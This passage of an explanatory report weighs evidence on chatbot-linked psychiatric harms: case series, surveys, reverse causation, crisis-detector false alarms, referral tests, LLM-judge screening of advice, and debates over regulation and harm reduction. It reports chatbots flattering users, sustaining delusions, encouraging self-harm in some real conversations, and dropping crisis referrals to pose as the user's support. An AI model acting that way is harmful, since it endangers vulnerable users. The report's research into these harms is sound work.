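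Of those 28 cases, 24 came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering and agreeing with its users. But ChatGPT's weekly users increased sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, so most cases would have fallen after May 2024 even if GPT-4o had been no worse than its predecessor.

The Danish rate is about five times the Vanderbilt rate, but it covers several kinds of harm, while the Vanderbilt rate covers only psychosis. Both rates are per patient, not per chatbot user. Both also depend on a clinician asking about chatbots or a patient mentioning them, so they are best read as minimum figures for people already in psychiatric care.

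In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) analysed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete information on outcomes, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. These figures count articles, not cases, so a suicide covered in ten articles is counted ten times. Only one of the 61 articles drew on police or medical documents, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots. Chung and colleagues note that the articles cannot show how common these outcomes are among chatbot users.

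### Distress, chatbots and the alternatives

Surveys include people who are well, so they allow comparison. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analysed answers from 20,847 adults in spring 2025. Among those who used AI at least daily, 32% had symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with about 26% of the rest. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had about 30% higher odds of such symptoms. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

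Chatbots may make people depressed, but depressed people may also turn to chatbots more. Epidemiologists call the second possibility reverse causation, and Perlis and colleagues say their results fit it equally well. A third factor, such as an earlier psychiatric illness, could also cause both. The results also show no clear dose-response relationship like the one for smoking. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The difference between the two groups of users is well within the margin of error.

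*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026), a smaller survey of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 recruited online, makes reverse causation more plausible. Respondents with symptoms suggesting a risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot. Among users, however, 22% of those with such symptoms chatted several times a day, compared with 10% of those without. Those with symptoms were also more likely to want emotional support. But a chatbot that holds the attention of vulnerable people could produce the same pattern.

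Causation may well run both ways. Moore and colleagues studied nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people and concluded that users often start a delusion and the chatbot keeps it going. These people are not representative of users, since the team relied partly on a Canadian organisation that collects accounts of such experiences. Better evidence would come from following people over time, as Doll and Hill did with smoking, or from asking a random half of volunteers to stop using chatbots for a while. Few studies have done either so far. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, found mainly conceptual work, tests with invented patients, and correlations.

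Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise. In one experiment he describes, participants spent 15 minutes talking with an AI model, talking with an anonymous stranger, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking with the AI model and talking with a stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. The AI model therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger.

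What would have happened without the chatbot matters even more in conversations about suicide. An imperfect reply that mentions a crisis line may help a teenager who would otherwise have told nobody, but even a reply that meets OpenAI's guidelines could leave a teenager worse off if they would otherwise have called that crisis line. Mengesha and colleagues agree that a full analysis would subtract the harm that AI prevents, but their estimate contains no data on what users would have done otherwise. Tappin adds that these alternatives change as chatbots spread, because the friend someone might have called may be busy talking to a chatbot too.

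### Updates, company data and attackers

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. A vaccination campaign would take months or years to reach that many people. An update can make replies worse just as quickly, so researchers would do better to compare the periods before and after each update than whole calendar years. Sudden changes could also help them establish causes. If chatbots were worsening psychosis and the October update reduced this effect, new cases per user should have dropped soon afterwards. The Vanderbilt records cover a long enough period to check, but 28 cases are too few to show a drop.

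Such research depends on data that the companies hold. In disease surveillance, the doctor who reports a case usually has no stake in the product that caused it, but a chatbot company sells the product, reads the logs, and decides which replies count as undesired and what to publish. As of May 2026, Google had not released a figure for Gemini comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its figure, but it says that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, and Mengesha and colleagues' trends depend on the method of measurement staying the same. A California law in force since January 2026 requires reports on companion chatbots to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which could eventually provide a record that companies don't control.

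Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because attackers hide their actions and change their methods when defences improve. Mengesha and colleagues, studying AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, found that recorded data breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They suspect the fall reflects a change in which organisations contributed data. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, so exposure is also unknown, and they did not classify either trend.

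The researchers also could not classify deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and older surveys suggest that fewer than one fraud victim in 20 complains to an official body. The result could also reverse depending on the measure of exposure. Harm per internet user probably rose, because the number of Americans online barely changed, but harm per attempted scam may have fallen, because attempts seem to have grown even faster than losses. The researchers lean towards the second view but cannot show that it is correct.

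The method can also fail for reasons other than concealment. Mengesha and colleagues also could not classify wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, partly because nobody systematically records how often state and local police run such searches. Unlike fraudsters, police departments could be required to publish that number.

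## Preventing harm from chatbots and AI advice

Lawmakers are regulating chatbots without waiting for better data. In the first seven months of 2026, 16 US states passed laws on chatbots, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. Most of the bills require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to refer users in crisis to a helpline. Researchers have tested a few such measures, but mostly by checking what chatbots write, and hardly any have studied whether fewer people are harmed.

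### Safer products and age limits

Primary prevention would change the chatbot or keep some people away from it. The best-documented design change is still OpenAI's October 2025 update, after which undesired replies about suicide became rarer. Other proposals target features that keep people talking. JCOTS suggests that chatbots should by default flatter users less, stop imitating emotions and let people leave without making them feel guilty. In an experiment it describes, researchers assigned 3,000 people to different kinds of conversation with an AI model. Those who received uncritical agreement found later conversations with people harder and less satisfying. Flattery therefore seems to have some effect, but these effects are much less serious than psychosis or suicide. The commission acknowledges that there is little evidence that any design feature causes harm across a population.

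ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 New York will prohibit companion chatbots from flattering users under 18, encouraging them to keep secrets or suggesting that the chatbot has emotions. Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum warns that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. To enforce the law, the state will need a case definition of flattery that settles, for example, whether it includes saying "well done" to a child who has solved an equation. A California law signed in September leaves the design to developers but requires them to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

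In 2025, Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chats, its main product. Whether this helped them depends on where they went instead. In a test that JCOTS cites, researchers simulated teenagers' emergencies on 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22% of the time, so a teenager who moved from Character.AI to ChatGPT was probably safer in a crisis. But a ban on companion products alone would miss most of teenagers' chatbot use. In a 2025 survey, 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI.

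Age limits also require age checks, which teenagers can often get around and which may force everyone to hand over more personal data. In the think-tank report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) regards age verification and blanket bans as ineffective measures copied from social media policy, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls. Parents already have some controls, but they have to manage them separately for each product, and people whom the Virginia commission interviewed said that some of the controls don't work well.

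### Asking patients about chatbots

Clinicians could help with secondary prevention by asking patients about their chatbot use. In a December 2025 opinion article in *The BMJ*, Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour proposed that clinicians treat problematic chatbot use as a possible risk factor when they assess a patient with a disturbed mental state. The article was not externally peer reviewed. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, clinicians would first ask gently about chatbot use, particularly around holidays, and then, if necessary, about compulsive use, dependency and emotional attachment. Shaddy Saba of New York University goes further, proposing in a paper covered by Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) that mental health workers ask about AI use as they ask about sleep, exercise and alcohol.

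Asking the question takes a minute and would improve the kind of patient records that researchers in Denmark and Tennessee had to rely on. Like any active surveillance, it would also increase the number of recorded cases.

Nobody knows yet which questions about patients' use of AI work best. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, found none that had been validated for screening. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, offer an interview guide on five topics: how patients use AI, why they use it, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily life. They drew the topics from the literature, did not test them on patients, and state that the guide is not a screening instrument. The guide has no cutoff score for concern, so nobody can say how many at-risk patients it would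 miss.

### Why most alarms would be false

Many people at risk never see a clinician, but software can scan every message they send to a chatbot. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which would be a good result for such a difficult task. Suppose also that 0.15% of users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's weekly figure for ChatGPT. Among a million users, the detector would produce these results:

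| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%. Users who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are true cases. For half its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 740 of the users who are not at risk. In a psychiatric clinic where 5% of patients were at risk, 83% of the same detector's flags would be right. This is a good reason to ask psychiatric patients about chatbots before asking everyone who visits a doctor.

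Test sets for crisis filters usually contain a far larger share of crisis messages than ordinary traffic does, so a filter's flags can be correct much more often in testing than in use. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), about a filter from the health technology company Verily, projects how the share of correct flags changes with the share of messages that involve a crisis.

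Whether 12% is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the chatbot only adds a crisis line to its reply, the false alarms seem acceptable, because nearly 10,000 people see a phone number they do not need while 1,350 see one that might help them. A Virginia Senate bill, which legislators sent to the commission for study, would have required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours when a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. Companies using this detector would have made almost 10,000 mistaken reports per million users. An unexpected police visit can be frightening or dangerous, and users who hear about such visits may stop confiding in anyone.

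Doctors usually deal with this by adding a second test, such as a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram. If human reviewers read the flagged conversations, confirmed 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirmed 5% of the others, about 71% of the flags they confirmed would be correct. But the two steps would miss 285 people at risk, compared with 150 for the first step alone, and reviewers would read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were not at risk.

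False alarms also accumulate. If the detector ran every week and its errors were independent, within a year it would wrongly flag about 41% of the users who were never at risk. The true figure would probably be lower, because the same people (crime novelists, for example) would tend to set off the detector repeatedly.

Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms, because normally nobody reads the conversations that the software doesn't flag. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, clinicians looked for missed cases by reviewing 600 conversations drawn at random, whether or not the software had flagged them. If such a sample contains no missed cases, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. That limit is useful for a chatbot that many distressed people use. But if only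 0.15% of conversations involved a risk, a sample of 600 would contain about one of them, and finding no missed cases would be very weak evidence that the software detects risk reliably.

### After the chatbot suggests a crisis line

Crisis referral and care are the main forms of tertiary prevention, and chatbots now handle referral almost perfectly in tests. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots, each in 150 scripted conversations about suicidal thoughts. All 2,550 conversations included a referral to outside help, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply.

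The scripted user then refused help up to ten times, and the researchers counted the refusals before each chatbot stopped recommending help. Chatbots kept recommending it for an average of 1.26 more refusals if the user had disclosed an intention to die than if the user had expressed only passive thoughts of death. Those that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which is worrying because the chatbot then takes the place of the help it has stopped recommending. More persistence may not be better, however. Someone who sees the same phone number for the tenth time may close the app, and a test with a scripted user cannot measure whether a real person would have called.

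Chatbots can do much worse in real conversations than in tests of their first reply. In Moore and colleagues' study of 19 people, chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56% of cases when users disclosed suicidal thoughts, and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%, according to JCOTS. These people were not typical users, but their conversations were long, and some studies suggest that safeguards can fail as a conversation goes on, which a test of the first reply would miss.

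Some developers want the chatbot to provide the care itself. In one study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, depression and anxiety improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three months.

### Screening the advice instead of the user

Tempest-Walters proposes to screen what AI systems recommend to professionals in hospitals, banks and law firms, under the name "AI epidemiology". A language model acting as a judge compares each exchange with the institution's rules and the available evidence, and fills in most of the eight fields. An invented mortgage application shows how this would work:

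| Field | Entry in the mortgage example |
|---|---|
| Mission (the task) | Assess whether to approve the mortgage |
| Conclusion | Reject it |
| Justification | The applicant has a short employment history |
| Risk level | Medium, because further action could repair the harm |
| Policy alignment | High, because the rejection follows the lender's policy |
| Evidential alignment | Low, because employment history predicts default poorly once income stability is known |
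| Override | Yes, the loan officer contests the advice |
| Corrective option | Conditional approval |

Because the score is low, the loan officer looks again and tells the AI system how the applicant has recovered since a past bankruptcy. The system then changes its recommendation. Across thousands of records, the lender might notice that applicants with a past bankruptcy often receive poorly supported refusals, the kind of pattern that incident databases tend to miss.

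Tempest-Walters tried the scoring on 19 fictional rheumatology cases. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists had each written a treatment plan for every case, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 57 plans twice. Reliability between the two runs was 0.83 for policy alignment and 0.77 for evidential alignment, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.75 counts as good. For risk level it was only 0.16, although the two runs gave the same rating 88% of the time. Gemini had rated 52 of the 57 plans high-risk, which left almost no variation for the statistic to measure.

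These figures show only that the judge's scores are consistent, and the trial used settings that reduce random variation. The scores could still be consistently wrong. The system flags any advice that scores below "high" on either kind of alignment, and only 42% of the specialists' plans scored high on evidence. It would therefore have flagged at least 11 of their 19 plans, compared with at least 12 of GPT-4's. Tempest-Walters explains that the judge could credit only evidence in the guideline it was given, while the specialists also relied on evidence from elsewhere. That explanation is reasonable, but doctors would soon ignore a system that flagged most of their specialists' plans.

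The cases were fictional, so there were no patient outcomes to compare with the scores. Tempest-Walters also acknowledges that a language model that judges other language models may share their errors, whereas a laboratory test used in epidemiology cannot have the condition it measures. Choosing a judge from a different company reduces this problem but does not remove it. Doctors' overrides cannot establish whether the scores are right either, because the doctors see the scores before they decide.

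### Safer use where bans would fail

Screening of any kind does not settle whether people should rely on chatbots for medical or emotional help at all. Advocates of harm reduction reply that many already do. In a survey that JCOTS cites, 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) argues that banning such tools in medicine would be impractical and could drive their use underground. The paper models its approach on needle exchanges, which reduce HIV infections among people who inject drugs.

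In a case invented by Moëll and Sand Aronsson, a specialist who cannot explain a patient's symptoms pastes the details into a public chatbot on a personal phone, which breaks the hospital's privacy rules. Another rule would probably not stop a doctor who is already breaking one, but a secure chatbot approved by the hospital might. They recommend that patients learn to check what a chatbot tells them and that verification be mandatory for clinicians. In another of their cases, however, a rushed doctor skims a discharge summary drafted by AI and misses a medication error. Checking is likely to fail in this way because people turn to AI when they are short of time. Moëll and Sand Aronsson did not test their recommendations.

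Kumari and Otermans think restriction is unlikely to work or to be proportionate. They point out that heavy chatbot use by lonely or distressed people may reflect a lack of company or mental health care, which taking away the chatbot would not provide. They recommend less affirming replies, clear signs of uncertainty, explanations of how chatbots work, and referral to human help, alongside wider efforts to reduce loneliness. This is probably the most persuasive form of harm reduction, because it also addresses why people take the risk.

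AI can affect people who never chose to use it. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit, in *AI Governance*, call AI a structural determinant of health, meaning that it shapes the social, economic and political conditions that make people healthy or ill. For example, a model that decides who gets a loan affects who can buy a home and build savings. Advice on using AI safely doesn't help the applicant, because the lender is the one using the model, so any remedy has to come from the lender or the law.

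Wagner and colleagues apply harm reduction to governance, arguing that an imperfect policy that works soon may be better than an ideal one that arrives late. Legislation is slow and AI changes quickly, so they would start with voluntary standards that experts can revise, and later tie them to legal incentives. American regulators already use a similar approach for hospitals, relying on a private accreditation body's standards. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary standards are weakly enforced. A review they cite covered 638 sets of voluntary AI standards and identified 78 themes, none of which focused on public health.

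Their argument looked stronger in 2024 than it does now, because state legislatures have since moved fairly quickly on chatbots. But New York has had trouble defining flattery, which is the kind of problem they predicted. JCOTS also concludes from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments have been largely ineffective.

### The case for red lines

In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, a collection of letters in Issues in Science and Technology from winter 2026, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy calls for a federal ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors as a starting point. The founder argues that dependency is "a monetization strategy" and that voluntary safeguards would have to overcome the companies' commercial incentives. The letter compares the current situation to letting drug companies test unapproved medicines on teenagers.

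The comparison with needle exchanges faces a serious objection. People who inject drugs bear most of the risk themselves and did not design the drug, whereas a chatbot company designs the product, knows more about it than anyone else, and may earn more the longer people talk to it. Tobacco companies once promoted "light" cigarettes as a safer choice, but many smokers made up for the lower nicotine by inhaling more deeply.

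Kumari and Otermans partly answer the objection. They describe responsibility as "shared, but not equal" and place more of it on developers, who control the design, than on users. They also want clearer standards for companies, though without premature regulation. Their suggestion that safety features may strengthen trust and long-term use is less convincing. That may be true of a medical assistant, but emotional reliance is much of what companies sell in a companion chatbot, so discouraging it weakens the product.

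Harm reduction is also compatible with some bans. Many countries forbid the sale of cigarettes to children while helping adults quit or switch to something safer. The claim that bans fail is much weaker for a companion app than for heroin, because Character.AI could close its open-ended chats to minors by changing its own product, while enforcing drug prohibition means stopping countless dealers. A ban on emotional support from general-purpose chatbots would be harder to enforce, because the same chatbot also helps with homework, and determined users could run a downloaded model on their own computers.

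In a jointly written letter in Issues in Science and Technology, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argues that blocking teenagers' access to chatbots would also do harm, because they will need to be fluent with AI. He proposes a compromise in which a minor chooses a role for the chatbot, such as tutor or companion, at the start of each conversation, and the role is then locked. The companion role could be unavailable below a certain age. This would limit what the chatbot does without banning it, but it would work only if a chatbot locked into the tutor role reliably refused to act as a companion.

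Age limits would leave out some adults who need protection. Another letter in the collection describes people with dementia, who may not understand that they are talking to a machine and so cannot give informed consent.
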